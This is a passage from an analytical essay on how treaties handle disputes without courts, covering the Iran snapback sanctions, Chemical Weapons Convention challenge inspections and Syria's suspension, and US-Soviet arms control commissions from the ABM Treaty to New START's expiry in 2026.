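Iran, Russia and China say the sanctions never returned. They object, among other things, that the E3 skipped the steps required before going to the Security Council. In its *Foreign Ministry statement on the United Kingdom, Germany, and France's unlawful actions* (2025), the Russian Foreign Ministry says the Joint Commission never met to consider the E3's complaint, so their notice to the Council creates no duties for anyone. The E3 (2025) answer that they had started the dispute process in January 2020, as the deal's coordinator acknowledged, and then negotiated for months.

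The dates partly support each side. A timeline in Iran Watch's *JCPOA Dispute Resolution Mechanism* shows that the E3 started the process on 14 January 2020, although Russia maintains that they did not. It also shows that the participants extended the commission's discussion indefinitely three weeks later, so the opening stage was still unfinished when the E3 went to the Security Council in 2025.

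Britain also argues that the resolution requires only a participant's notification. The wording supports this, because paragraph 11 starts the 30-day clock when a participant notifies the Council, and paragraph 10 only "encourages" participants to use the deal's own procedures first. But paragraph 37 of the deal calls for the notice to describe the complainant's good-faith efforts to exhaust those procedures, which would be pointless if a complainant could ignore them. The British reading is probably stronger, because the resolution is what binds UN members. A court could reasonably decide otherwise, but no court has the power to decide the question here.

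Iran also argues that the E3 had lost the right to complain by breaking the deal themselves. It says they did too little to make up for the American sanctions and kept some of their own sanctions after October 2023, when they were due to lift them. Iran's complaint about its lost trade is fair. But unlike the United States, the E3 never left the deal, and they cited Iran's earlier breaches as the reason for keeping their sanctions. If an alleged breach were enough to disqualify a complainant, almost any respondent could avoid the procedure with a counter-accusation. In their notice, the E3 (2025) wrote that each was acting individually, which presumably meant that an objection to one of them would not invalidate the other two notices.

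The last objection is that Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025, ending all UN measures against Iran. After the vote on 26 September, Russia's representative said, "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback" (United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*). This objection adds nothing to the other two, because paragraph 9 of the resolution cancels the expiry if snapback has already happened. The resolution could therefore have expired in October only if the notice was void, in which case the sanctions had never returned.

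### Sanctions that states have to carry out

The sanctions returned without a vote, signature or appointment, but applying them requires all three. Governments have to freeze accounts and stop shipments, and the restored resolutions assign monitoring to a Security Council committee and an independent panel of experts. In August 2025, Security Council Report had already mentioned that Russia and China might obstruct the committee and the panel.

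The Council appoints the panel's experts by consensus. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, proposed members after the sanctions returned, but the Council never approved them, so the panel did no work in its first year. Its mandate also needed renewing by 26 September 2026. The snapback clause reversed the effect of a veto in one vote, but the older resolutions it restored depend on ordinary votes, in which a veto blocks action. The WTO's rule for appointing appeal judges left a similar gap.

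By then Iran was at war again and had been fighting the United States for more than six months. In early September 2026 the United States destroyed five Iranian oil tankers, while Iran struck American targets in Jordan, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). On 9 September the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Twenty-three members voted in favour, three (Russia, China and Niger) voted against, and eight abstained. Iran replied that it had committed no violation and that inspectors had no access because its facilities had been attacked (Xinhua, *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council*, 2026).

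The previous referral, in 2006, led to sanctions because Russia and China allowed them. This time both countries condemned the referral on the day of the vote, and Council action is unlikely, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). A referral puts Iran on the Council's agenda, but any action requires a resolution.

On 17 September the Council voted on an American proposal to extend the expert panel's mandate for a year. Eleven members voted in favour and Pakistan and Somalia abstained, but Russia and China vetoed the proposal, so the mandate ended (Nichols 2026, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*). Russia argued that the Council could not hold the meeting because the Iranian nuclear issue had left its agenda the previous October. France replied that the old resolutions had been in force since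 snapback and that the Secretary-General had acknowledged this (Anadolu 2026, *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*).

| Decision | Result if the Council cannot agree | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the UN sanctions lifted | Sanctions return | They returned in September 2025, in the European view |
| Appointing the expert panel | No experts | The panel never began work |
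| Extending the panel's mandate | The mandate ends | Russia and China vetoed the extension |
| Acting on the IAEA's referral | No new measures | Russia and China oppose action |

In the first row, a deadlock helps the states that want pressure on Iran, and in the other rows it helps Iran. The E3 could therefore obtain a legal result that Russia and China could not block, but could not make either country act on it. Even a perfect rule for what happens in a deadlock would not have solved that problem, because UN members have to carry out the sanctions themselves and the Council would need another resolution to punish those that refuse.

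It is hard to say how much the returned sanctions have cost Iran, because the United States and Europe already had their own sanctions and the war has disrupted Iran's trade far more visibly. The UN measures should matter most to countries that had no sanctions on Iran and now have a legal duty, or an excuse, to impose them. Without the panel, it will be harder to find out which of these countries impose them.

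The United States now wants the Council to appoint a chair for the sanctions committee and update the list of sanctioned people and companies. France is looking for other ways to enforce the measures. One model is the monitoring team that several governments set up outside the UN after Russia ended expert monitoring of North Korea in 2024, according to Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026). A similar team for Iran would not need Russian or Chinese consent. But its members would be France, Germany, Britain, the United States and perhaps some of their allies, so Iran's trading partners could dismiss its findings as the work of Iran's opponents.

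## Inspection disputes under the Chemical Weapons Convention

Snapback let a single government start the return of sanctions on Iran without proving that Iran had broken the deal. The Chemical Weapons Convention has far more rules for investigating possible violations. It took effect in 1997, and its 193 members promise never to make, keep or use chemical weapons. Many toxic chemicals also have peaceful uses, so inspectors visit commercial chemical plants as well as military sites, according to the Arms Control Association's *Verifying the Chemical Weapons Ban*.

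The inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), under a Director-General. All member states sit in its Conference, and 41 sit on its Executive Council. A dispute can go to the International Court of Justice only if both sides agree, so in practice no judge decides whether a member has cheated. Trapp (2019), in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, describes that decision as political, with the Council playing the central part. Some of the Convention's negotiators wanted each government to decide for itself.

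Most early breaches involved paperwork. At the end of 1999, almost a third of members' initial declarations were missing, and the United States was late to declare its chemical industry. The OPCW avoided the word "non-compliance" and sent people to help, which slowly worked. That approach suits a state that can't manage its obligations, but not one that is hiding weapons.

### From a question to an inspection

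The treaty's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* gives a suspicious member several options.

| Step | Time limit | If doubts remain |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the other state directly | Answer within 10 days | Ask through the Council |
| Ask through the Executive Council | The question goes out within 24 hours, and the answer is due within 10 days | Ask again; the Council may have experts study the evidence |
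| Special session of the Council | None | The Council may recommend measures |
| Special session of the Conference | 60 days after the request to the Council, or earlier if urgent | The Conference may recommend measures |
| Challenge inspection | At least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives in the country | The Council reviews the inspectors' report |

A challenge inspection is a short-notice inspection of a suspected site at another member's request. Gade (2013), a former chief inspector at the OPCW, calls it the Convention's most significant provision. States "should, whenever possible" first try to resolve their doubts by talking, but they don't have to. Any member can demand an inspection anywhere on another member's territory, and that member has to allow it.

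The accused state gets more than 12 hours' warning before inspectors enter the site. After the team lands, the state has up to 108 hours to negotiate the site's boundary and prepare the site. Inspectors might therefore not enter until five days after the state learned of the request, although they can watch the exits and check departing vehicles in the meantime.

### How many votes it takes to stop an inspection

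The Council can stop an inspection only within 12 hours of receiving the request, and only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention. Stopping it takes the votes of three-quarters of all members, or 31 of 41, so the inspection goes ahead if 11 members vote no, abstain or miss the meeting. The state requesting the inspection and the state to be inspected can't vote. When both sit on the Council, 31 of the other 39 members must vote to stop the inspection, so it goes ahead if nine of them don't.

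Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, by contrast, an inspection would go ahead only if at least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's council approved it. The treaty is not in force because several states that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not done so.

| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Nuclear test ban treaty |
|---|---|---|
| If the council does nothing | Inspection | No inspection |
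| Time to decide | 12 hours | 96 hours |
| Members needed to block | 31 of 41 (76%), all voting to stop it | 22 of 51 (43%), who need only withhold approval |
| The same, if accuser and accused both sit on the council | 31 of the other 39 | 20 of the other 49 |

How abstentions count matters at least as much as the size of the blocking group, because many governments prefer not to take sides between powerful states. Their abstentions help the accuser under the chemical weapons rule but would protect the accused under the test ban. A great power might well persuade 20 governments to abstain, but it would struggle to get 31 to vote against an inspection within 12 hours.

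The test ban treaty partly makes up for this because an accuser could rely on data from a shared network of monitoring stations, whereas a state that suspects a hidden chemical weapon usually has only its own intelligence. The default also changes once an inspection has begun. After the inspectors' progress report, due within 25 days, the inspection continues unless a majority of all the members votes to end it, but drilling needs a majority in favour. The drafters seem to have decided separately for each step whether a deadlock should let the inspectors proceed.

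### How managed access protects other secrets

A government that has no chemical weapons to hide may still want to keep its aircraft or codes secret. Few governments would accept inspections anywhere at short notice without some protection for those secrets. The Convention therefore provides for managed access, a set of rules that lets the inspected state limit what inspectors see as long as they can still answer the question they came to investigate.

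Suppose a member suspects that a missile factory contains nerve agent. The factory's managers may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. They can ask that chemical tests report only whether listed chemicals are present, so that the results don't reveal what the missiles are made of. If there are many similar buildings, they can let the inspectors choose a few at random.

The state must help the inspectors, and if it offers less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to agree on another way to show that it is complying. The inspectors' report to the Council must also assess how much access and cooperation they got, so the Council will learn if a state covered up half the factory, though the state may still keep its secrets.

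### Why no state has asked for a challenge inspection

No member has ever requested a challenge inspection. The United States accused Iran of violations in the Convention's first years but never requested one. The Executive Council's voting rule makes an inspection very hard to stop, so it can't explain the lack of requests.

A more likely reason is that the accuser fears the inspectors will find nothing. Suppose a government is 80 percent sure that a site holds illegal weapons. Inspectors arriving after five days have an even chance of finding proof if the weapons are there, and will find nothing if they are not. The chance of a clean report is then 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 = 60 percent. After a clean report the government should still be 67 percent sure (0.4/0.6), but the accused state will tell everyone that inspectors have cleared it.

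The accuser also has to hand over the information behind its suspicion, which may expose a spy or show what its satellites can see. It may face an inspection request in return. Cuba, for example, has accused the United States of breaking the Convention at its base in Guantánamo Bay, and American officials would presumably not want an inspection there.

A kinder explanation is that the threat of an inspection is enough to make states answer questions in private, just as parties settle because a court is available. These exchanges would leave no public record, so it's hard to say how common they are. But a threat that nobody has carried out in almost 30 years loses force, and it didn't stop Syria from keeping chemical bombs for more than a decade after it joined the Convention in 2013.

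In April 2018 the United States, Britain and France fired missiles at sites they linked to Syria's chemical weapons. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) reports that Paul Walker of Green Cross International, an environmental group, asked why the United States had not requested a challenge inspection if it knew so much about the sites. One answer is that OPCW inspectors had visited the main target, a research centre at Barzah, under a separate arrangement the previous November and had seen no violations. Another is that the three governments wanted to punish a chemical attack a week earlier, which an inspection could not do. The strikes didn't settle the matter, since the Pentagon acknowledged that Syria had probably kept some ability to attack again.

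### Questions to Russia

In March 2018 a nerve agent poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian double agent, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. Britain asked Russia directly for an explanation and gave it until the end of the next day. Russia denied involvement and objected that Article IX allows ten days to answer, though ten days is the limit and the text calls for an answer "as soon as possible". OPCW experts invited by Britain confirmed which nerve agent it was but did not say who had used it. Russia then proposed a joint investigation. Britain was unwilling to let the suspect help run the inquiry, and the Council rejected the proposal by 15 votes to 6, with 17 abstentions.

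Members used the formal procedure after the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned in August 2020 with an agent of the same family. In October 2021, 45 of them sent Russia questions under Article IX. Russia replied within the ten-day deadline, but largely with questions of its own, and complained that Germany, where doctors had treated Navalny, was withholding evidence.

Under Article IX, a state that asks another for clarification must receive an answer, and the asking state decides whether that answer is adequate. If it isn't, the asking state can pose more questions, seek a special session or request a challenge inspection. The 45 states could have requested an inspection, but it is unclear where they would have sent the inspectors, because a small laboratory can make the tiny amount of nerve agent needed to poison one person.

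### The vote to let the OPCW name perpetrators

OPCW investigators in Syria could at first say only whether chemical weapons had been used, not who had used them. A joint team with the United Nations named those responsible until Russia ended its mandate with a Security Council veto in November 2017. Britain and its allies then turned to the OPCW's Conference, where no state has a veto. The Conference seeks consensus but can decide by two-thirds of the votes cast if that fails.

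In June 2018, the Conference of the States Parties voted 82 to 24 to let the OPCW identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria. The proposal needed a two-thirds majority, which was 71 of the 106 votes cast. That November, Russia and its allies opposed funding for the new investigation team and lost again, 99 to 27.

Russia argued that the Convention has no provision for assigning blame, so the new power required an amendment. That would have given Russia a veto, because a single negative vote defeats an amendment. Supporters replied that the treaty requires the Conference to review compliance, and that reviewing compliance with a ban on using chemical weapons requires asking who used them. Trapp also lists finding the weapons' origin, if possible, among the purposes of an investigation into alleged use. The supporters' reply is fairly strong, but finding a weapon's origin is not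 quite the same as naming the air force that dropped it. Russia's objection resembles the American complaint that the WTO's Appellate Body created obligations nobody had agreed to.

Russia also said that assigning blame was a matter for the Security Council. This objection is easier to answer, because the OPCW's investigators can't punish anyone or authorise force, and governments remain free to reject their findings.

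The third dispute was over evidence. Russia complained that the investigators relied on samples and witness accounts they had not gathered at the scene themselves. This is a weakness in any investigation, but Syria's government had kept the team out by refusing to cooperate, so it was badly placed to complain that the investigators had not gone to the scene.

The victory weakened consensus within the OPCW. Trapp writes that Syria and Salisbury polarised its decision-making bodies, and the November 2018 conference to review the Convention could not agree on a final document. The argument was continuing in June 2026, when China praised Syria's new government for cooperating but said that some of the OPCW's accountability mechanisms had exceeded their mandates, according to Xinhua's *China calls for early resolution of Syrian chemical weapons issue* (2026).

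### Syria loses its vote

In its first report, in April 2020, the new team found reasonable grounds to believe that Syria's air force had used sarin twice and chlorine once in attacks on Al-Lataminah in March 2017. It was the first time the OPCW's staff had formally accused a member of using chemical weapons, according to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*.

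In July 2020 the Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons and facilities behind the attacks, disclose any other chemical weapons it still had, and correct its original declaration. Syria did none of this (Abdulghany 2026, *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*). In April 2021 the Conference suspended Syria's rights to vote, stand for election to the Council and hold office in the organisation.

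| Decision | For | Against | Abstained | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming perpetrators (Conference, June 2018) | 82 | 24 | Not counted | 71 |
| Ninety-day demand to Syria (Council, July 2020) | 29 | 3 | 9 | 28 |
| Suspension of Syria's rights (Conference, April 2021) | 87 | 15 | 34 | 68 |

The 2021 vote reached two-thirds only because abstentions were not counted. The Oman Observer reported 87 votes in favor, which was 85 percent of the votes cast but would have been only 64 percent with abstentions included. The Council's demand in 2020 needed two-thirds of all 41 members, so an abstention had the same effect as a vote against, and the demand would have failed if two supporters had abstained. Acting on what inspectors find is therefore considerably harder under the Convention than starting an inspection, which is easy.

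No member had suffered this penalty before, according to Newsday (2026). It was mild, because Syria lost only one vote among 193 and could still attend meetings and submit documents. Syria also remained bound by all its obligations. President Bashar al-Assad's government kept its hidden weapons until rebels overthrew it in December 2024, so it evidently valued them more than its vote. The suspension put an official judgment on record, which may have helped governments justify their own sanctions, but there is no sign that it changed what Syria did.

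### Syria's file in 2026

Syria's new government let inspectors into sites that Assad's government had kept closed. In May 2026 they found undeclared chemical weapons, including rockets of the type used in the 2013 Ghouta attack, according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). In June Syria added facilities, munitions and storage sites to its declaration. This confirms that the original declaration was incomplete, which the OPCW had said for years and Russia had disputed. It doesn't by itself prove who carried out any particular attack.

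Under the 2021 decision, Syria would regain its rights only after completing everything the Council had demanded in 2020. It still had not done so on 29 June 2026, when 19 of the 26 issues that the OPCW had raised remained open. But in November 2025 the Conference had already authorised the Council to restore Syria's rights in view of "any progress made", adding that this set no precedent (OPCW, *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic*, 2025). The Council restored them by consensus on 9 July 2026, on a proposal that 67 states sponsored.

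This was probably sensible, since the penalty was for concealment and the new government was opening its sites. But a government suspended later will notice that members relaxed the condition when they liked the state's new rulers.

In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs discovered in May, the first declared chemical weapons they had seen destroyed in Syria since 2014. In early November they identified what they believe is equipment for making or using such weapons (Ibrahim 2026, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*). There may be much more to find, since Assad's government declared 26 locations and the OPCW suspects there were about 100 others.

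## US and Soviet arms control: commissions instead of courts

The OPCW has 193 members, so the others could outvote Russia over Syria. In a treaty between two states, neither can be outvoted, and neither the United States nor the Soviet Union would let outsiders judge its nuclear forces. Their arms control treaties instead set up commissions, where officials from both sides discussed suspected violations in private and could make decisions only if both sides agreed.

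### A commission of two

The model was the Standing Consultative Commission of 1972. Its main job was to oversee the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which the two governments had signed that May. The treaty banned nationwide defences against long-range missiles. Each side feared that a good enough defence would let the other strike first and survive the retaliation.

The commission's founding document, the 1972 *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Standing Consultative Commission* (reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists), is about a page long. It gave each government a commissioner, a deputy and whatever staff it needed. The commission was to meet in Geneva at least twice a year, and either commissioner could call an extra session. There was no neutral chair and no voting rule, since neither side could outvote the other. Rules adopted in 1973 kept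 the talks private unless both commissioners agreed to publish.

Under Article XIII of the ABM Treaty, the commission was to "consider" questions about compliance and situations that might look ambiguous (University of Minnesota Human Rights Library). Each side supplied information only "on a voluntary basis". The commission could not impose sanctions (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2017). If the two sides disagreed about a suspected violation, the accused state could carry on.

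Two later treaties followed the same design. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. New START capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers (text in James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, 2026).

| Treaty | Commission | Notice needed to withdraw | How the treaty ended |
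|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty (1972) | Standing Consultative Commission | 6 months | The United States withdrew in 2002 |
| INF Treaty (1987) | Special Verification Commission | 6 months | The United States withdrew in 2019 |
| New START (2010) | Bilateral Consultative Commission | 3 months | It expired in 2026 |

### Ambiguities the commission settled

The ABM Treaty banned testing air-defence equipment "in an ABM mode" but didn't define the phrase. In 1973 and 1974 the United States noticed that the Soviet Union was running a radar from its SA-5 anti-aircraft system during missile tests, perhaps to see whether it could track warheads. American officials raised this in the commission in 1975, and the activity soon stopped. The two sides then agreed on a statement defining the phrase. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia* (2000) describes such statements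 as the usual way to resolve the treaty's "gray" areas.

The commissioners signed two more "common understandings" in 1985, the Los Angeles Times reported in *U.S., Soviets Sign 2 Arms 'Understandings'*. One restricted the use of air-defence equipment at either side's missile-defence test ranges.

The Soviet Union had complaints too. It objected to large shelters that American crews put over missile silos during construction work, because satellites couldn't see underneath. The United States said the shelters kept out the weather, and in 1977 it cut their size by about half. (New START still has a line permitting "environmental shelters".)

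In all these cases both governments wanted the treaty to last, and neither lost much by changing a practice. A judge could have defined "ABM mode", but the two militaries probably knew better which definition they could accept.

### A radar in the wrong place

The ABM Treaty let each side build new missile-warning radars only on the edge of its territory, facing outward. A large radar deep inside a country could also help guide interceptors. Since such radars take years to build, the rule gave each side early notice if the other began preparing a nationwide missile defence.

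In July 1983 the United States detected a radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, about 750 kilometres from the nearest border and facing northeast across Soviet territory. The Washington Times' *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation* reports that the American commissioner, General Richard Ellis, told his Soviet counterpart, Viktor Starodubov, that the radar broke the ABM Treaty. The Soviet government answered that it was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed. A secret American report concluded that the radar couldn't track space launches at all.

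*Krasnoyarsk* (2019), by Stimson Center co-founder Michael Krepon in Arms Control Wonk, explains that the Soviet Union chose the site to save money. Krepon draws on a book by two former Soviet arms control experts. A lawful site in the far north, such as Norilsk, had brutal weather and no infrastructure, so Krasnoyarsk was cheaper. Space tracking served as a cover story. Krepon thinks the cover story was not entirely false, so the secret report may have gone too far.

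The commission made no progress on the radar for the next five years. The Soviet Union responded by accusing the United States of putting new radars outside US territory, at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in Britain. The United States said it was only modernising old ones. In November 1987 six senior Soviet officials, including the foreign minister, the defence minister and the head of the KGB, sent the leadership a list of options. The list survives in the National Security Archive's *Considerations on issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty*. One option was to freeze work at Krasnoyarsk for more than a year if the United States did the same in Britain. The last resort was to dismantle the radar's equipment if both sides promised not to leave the ABM Treaty for ten years.

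The Soviet Union made much the same offer publicly in July 1988, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*. The promise it wanted in return would have been valuable to it, because President Reagan was developing a missile defence that the treaty forbade him to deploy. The United States refused to make concessions in exchange for the removal of a radar that it said the Soviet Union had no right to build.

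American messages in the Office of the Historian's *277. Editorial Note* describe the argument at a review of the treaty that August. Over lunch on the first day, the Soviet negotiator, Viktor Karpov, conceded that the radar was in the wrong place. He offered to fit baffles that would narrow its beam and to let Americans inspect them. Three days later he asked the United States not to "rub its nose in it" if the Soviet Union gave way. By 30 August he said he had no instructions to destroy the radar and that a faction in the Kremlin strongly opposed destroying it. He suggested that the two countries run it together. The American delegate, William Burns, refused everything short of demolition.

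The review ended the next day without a joint statement. In its own statement, reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *United States Unilateral Statement Following ABM Treaty Review* (1988), the United States ruled out any new treaty on strategic arms while the radar stood. It also threatened to declare a material breach, meaning a violation serious enough to justify suspending or ending the ABM Treaty.

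In September 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted to the US Secretary of State, James Baker, that Krasnoyarsk was an early-warning radar and promised to dismantle it. The following month he told the Soviet parliament that the station, "equal in size to the Egyptian Pyramids", was an "open violation" (the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*). By then the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had written to President George H. W. Bush, dropping every condition. Dismantling began in May 1990 (The Washington Post's *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled*, 1990), and Bush and Gorbachev signed a strategic arms treaty, START, in July 1991.

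### Why the Soviet government gave way

The commission deserves little of the credit. It gave Ellis a place to raise the matter quietly, but the important offers were made at a negotiator's lunches, in meetings of ministers and in a letter between presidents. By August 1988 the two sides no longer disagreed about the main fact and were arguing about what the United States should give in return.

Gorbachev wanted a treaty that cut strategic weapons more than he wanted an unfinished radar, and the United States had made the radar's removal a condition of getting one. The clear wording of the rule also helped, because it left the Soviet Union with few defenders abroad. Krepon lists prominent American supporters of arms control who publicly rejected the Soviet story, including Robert McNamara and George Kennan. The radar had also helped Reagan's side argue for missile defence. The Christian Science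 Monitor's *And in Moscow* observed in 1989 that the Soviet admission removed one of the main American reasons for pressing ahead with it.

This may be a little unfair to the commission, since the United States hardly gave it a chance. Everard's *Arms Control Discourse* describes the commission as particularly active under President Carter but heavily downplayed during Reagan's first term, when the dispute began.

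A court ruling might have given Gorbachev some cover against the faction in the Kremlin, as the Bakassi judgment did for Nigeria's president. But if a court had taken the case in 1983, it would have ruled while an older Soviet leadership was in power. That leadership was on very bad terms with Washington, had no strategic arms treaty in prospect, and would quite likely have ignored the ruling.

### The 9M729 missile

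Any state with satellites could see where the Krasnoyarsk radar stood. The dispute that ended the INF Treaty was about a missile's range, which is much harder to establish.

In 2013 the United States told Russia privately that it suspected a test of a ground-launched cruise missile banned by the INF Treaty, and it made the accusation public in 2014. The treaty's Special Verification Commission met in November 2016, for the first time since 2003, and again in December 2017. For years Russia said it didn't know which missile the Americans meant. When the United States named the 9M729 in late 2017, Russia acknowledged the missile but denied that it could fly 500 kilometres.

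Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, explained the American case in November 2018. He said Russia had first flown the missile well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft. It had then flown the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile launcher. Each test looked legal by itself, but together they gave Russia a mobile missile with a banned range.

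Russia in turn accused the United States of putting launchers in Romania that could fire banned missiles. In January 2019 Russia displayed what it said were the 9M729's canister and launcher near Moscow and gave the missile's range as 480 kilometres. American officials did not attend, because no one can determine a missile's range by looking at its canister. The United States gave notice of withdrawal in February, Russia immediately suspended the treaty, and it ended on 2 August 2019.

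The two sides never produced a joint finding. NATO governments endorsed the American conclusion, but much of the evidence stayed secret, so other countries had to decide which side to believe. The treaty's inspections might have helped, but they had ended in 2001, on a schedule fixed in 1987. Some analysts proposed that Americans examine the 9M729 and Russians examine the launchers in Romania. A commission was the obvious place to arrange this exchange, but it never happened.

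Better procedure might not have saved the treaty. Krepon speculates that Russia's generals wanted back what Gorbachev had given away in 1987. The Trump administration had its own reason to leave, because China had never joined the treaty and had built many missiles of the banned kind. In 1989 the United States could offer the Soviet Union a treaty that Gorbachev badly wanted, but thirty years later it had nothing comparable to offer Russia and perhaps little wish to make an offer.

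### New START loses its inspections

New START allowed up to 18 inspections a year. Inspectors could choose a missile and count its warheads. The two sides carried out 328 inspections before pausing them in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022, six months after it invaded Ukraine, Russia refused to restart them. It complained that Western sanctions and visa rules stopped its own inspectors from travelling on equal terms.

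This was the kind of practical problem the Bilateral Consultative Commission existed to solve, and the two sides arranged to meet in Cairo in late November. Russia called off the meeting the day before. The commission couldn't meet without both sides, whereas the Indus court was able to proceed without India.

Two weeks earlier, Lewis and Stein (2022) had asked in a podcast, *New New START or New Finish?*, how inspections could work during a conventional war. In February 2023, President Putin said it was absurd to let Americans inspect bases that Ukraine had attacked with Western help. He suspended Russia's participation but promised to stay within the treaty's limits.

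New START has a clause on withdrawal but none on suspension. When Russia suspended the treaty in 2023, the United States called the suspension legally invalid, but no one had the authority to decide whether it was. If Russia had withdrawn, both sides would have been free of the limits after three months. By suspending, it closed its bases to inspectors while American forces stayed under the limits. The United States responded by withholding its own data. Even so, Chatham House's *The US and Russia's nuclear weapons treaty is set to expire* (2026) argued that the expectation of compliance with the limits was still shaping behaviour.

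### What has replaced New START

The treaty allowed one extension of up to five years, which the two sides used in 2021, so it had to end on 5 February 2026. In September 2025, Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year. Trump at first called that a good idea. On the day the treaty expired, he turned the offer down in favour of a "new, improved and modernized Treaty", as Antonov, Trevelyan and Landay (2026) report in *Trump rejects Putin offer of one-year extension of New START deployment limits*.

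Only a conditional Russian promise remained. Six days later, Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said Russia would respect the old limits only as long as the United States did (Liang 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). The United States has made no matching promise. It wants a treaty that covers Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons and China's growing arsenal, but China refuses to take part at this stage.

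The leaders of the United States, Russia and China met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no timetable and announced no arms control talks (Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026)). The next day Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said there were no grounds to expect a formal dialogue, either with the United States alone or with China as well, according to Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026).

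Neither side can now reliably count the other's warheads. Each side can count silos and submarines by satellite, but a Russian RS-20 missile looks the same from above whether it carries one warhead or ten. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, warned the Senate in February that Russia could quickly add warheads to its missiles if the United States began to exceed the limits. NTI, an American nonprofit, says that losing both the data and the commission makes worst-case planning more likely.

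### What held these treaties up without a judge

The first support was each side's ability to watch the other. The treaties call satellites and similar tools "national technical means of verification". Article X of New START has three rules about them: use them lawfully, don't interfere with the other side's, and don't hide weapons from them. A state therefore didn't need anyone's permission to look for violations, and hiding a weapon was itself a violation. (An AI treaty would get less from this. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, treat satellite images only as a supplement to other methods, such as monitoring devices on chips and broader intelligence work.)

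Each side could respond to a violation by ending the treaty, and that threat served as the penalty. Suppose a treaty is worth 10 a year to each side, and a secret violation brings the cheat an extra 15 a year until the other side finds out and ends the treaty. With ten years left to run, an honest state gets 100. A cheat gets 25 a year until discovery and nothing afterward, so cheating is worthwhile only if it stays hidden for more than four years. With two years left, it is worthwhile if it stays hidden for more than about ten months. Satellites that detect violations quickly can therefore deter cheating without a court when a treaty has many years left, but the deterrent is much weaker near the treaty's end.

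This calculation holds only if the violation brings no lasting advantage and the victim will end the treaty. Governments are often reluctant to end one. The United States put up with the Krasnoyarsk radar for six years without leaving the ABM Treaty, and looked for something else the Soviet Union wanted.

The third support was an easy way out. Under Article XIV of New START, a party could leave if it decided that "extraordinary events" had endangered its "supreme interests". It had to describe those events in its notice, but nobody could review the claim. This resembles the broadest American reading of the WTO's security exception, under which a state alone decides whether the exception applies. President George W. Bush used the ABM Treaty's similar withdrawal clause in December 2001. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) quotes his explanation that the treaty hindered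 defence against terrorists and "rogue-state missile attacks". Russia called the decision a mistake but had nowhere to appeal it.

A withdrawal clause makes signing less risky because a government knows it can always leave. But leaving also frees the other side from its obligations, and the notice period gives that side time to prepare.

### Whether commissions suit great powers better than courts

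Supporters of commissions can point out that the United States withdrew from the Nicaragua case and China never appeared in the South China Sea case, so a nuclear treaty with a compulsory court might have had no great powers as members. A commission also lets officials discuss secret weapons without revealing them to a foreign judge, and lets a government stop doing something without admitting fault. Karpov's plea about his country's nose suggests how much that matters. The treaty text didn't settle many of the questions, and rules that both militaries had helped to write were easier to obey than a verdict.

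Sceptics reply that a commission only writes down what each side's strength would have produced anyway. The radar disputes are good evidence for this view. Each superpower accused the other of breaking the same article. The Soviet Union, which needed a deal more, demolished its radar, while the United States kept the ones at Thule and Fylingdales. The United States said it was upgrading radars older than the treaty. That defence may well have been right, but no impartial body tested it, as a court would have. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2016) records a similar argument by critics about whole treaties, that Russia would probably have cut its forces with or without one.

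The sceptics explain the big disputes better than the small ones. Power had little to do with the SA-5 tests or the silo shelters, where each side gave up something minor because the other had asked and the treaty was worth keeping. In those disputes the commission changed behaviour, probably with less effort than a court would have needed. Once one side had broken a rule on purpose, the commission had almost no effect, and the result depended on what else the two governments wanted from each other.

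This arrangement was tolerable between two states with roughly equal arsenals, but a much weaker state would get very little from it. In the worked example at the start, a commission would leave the split at 75/25, because A could stop anything B started. Countries without a seat on the commission do even worse. Germany lay within range of the missiles that the INF Treaty banned, but it had no seat on the commission that failed to save the treaty.

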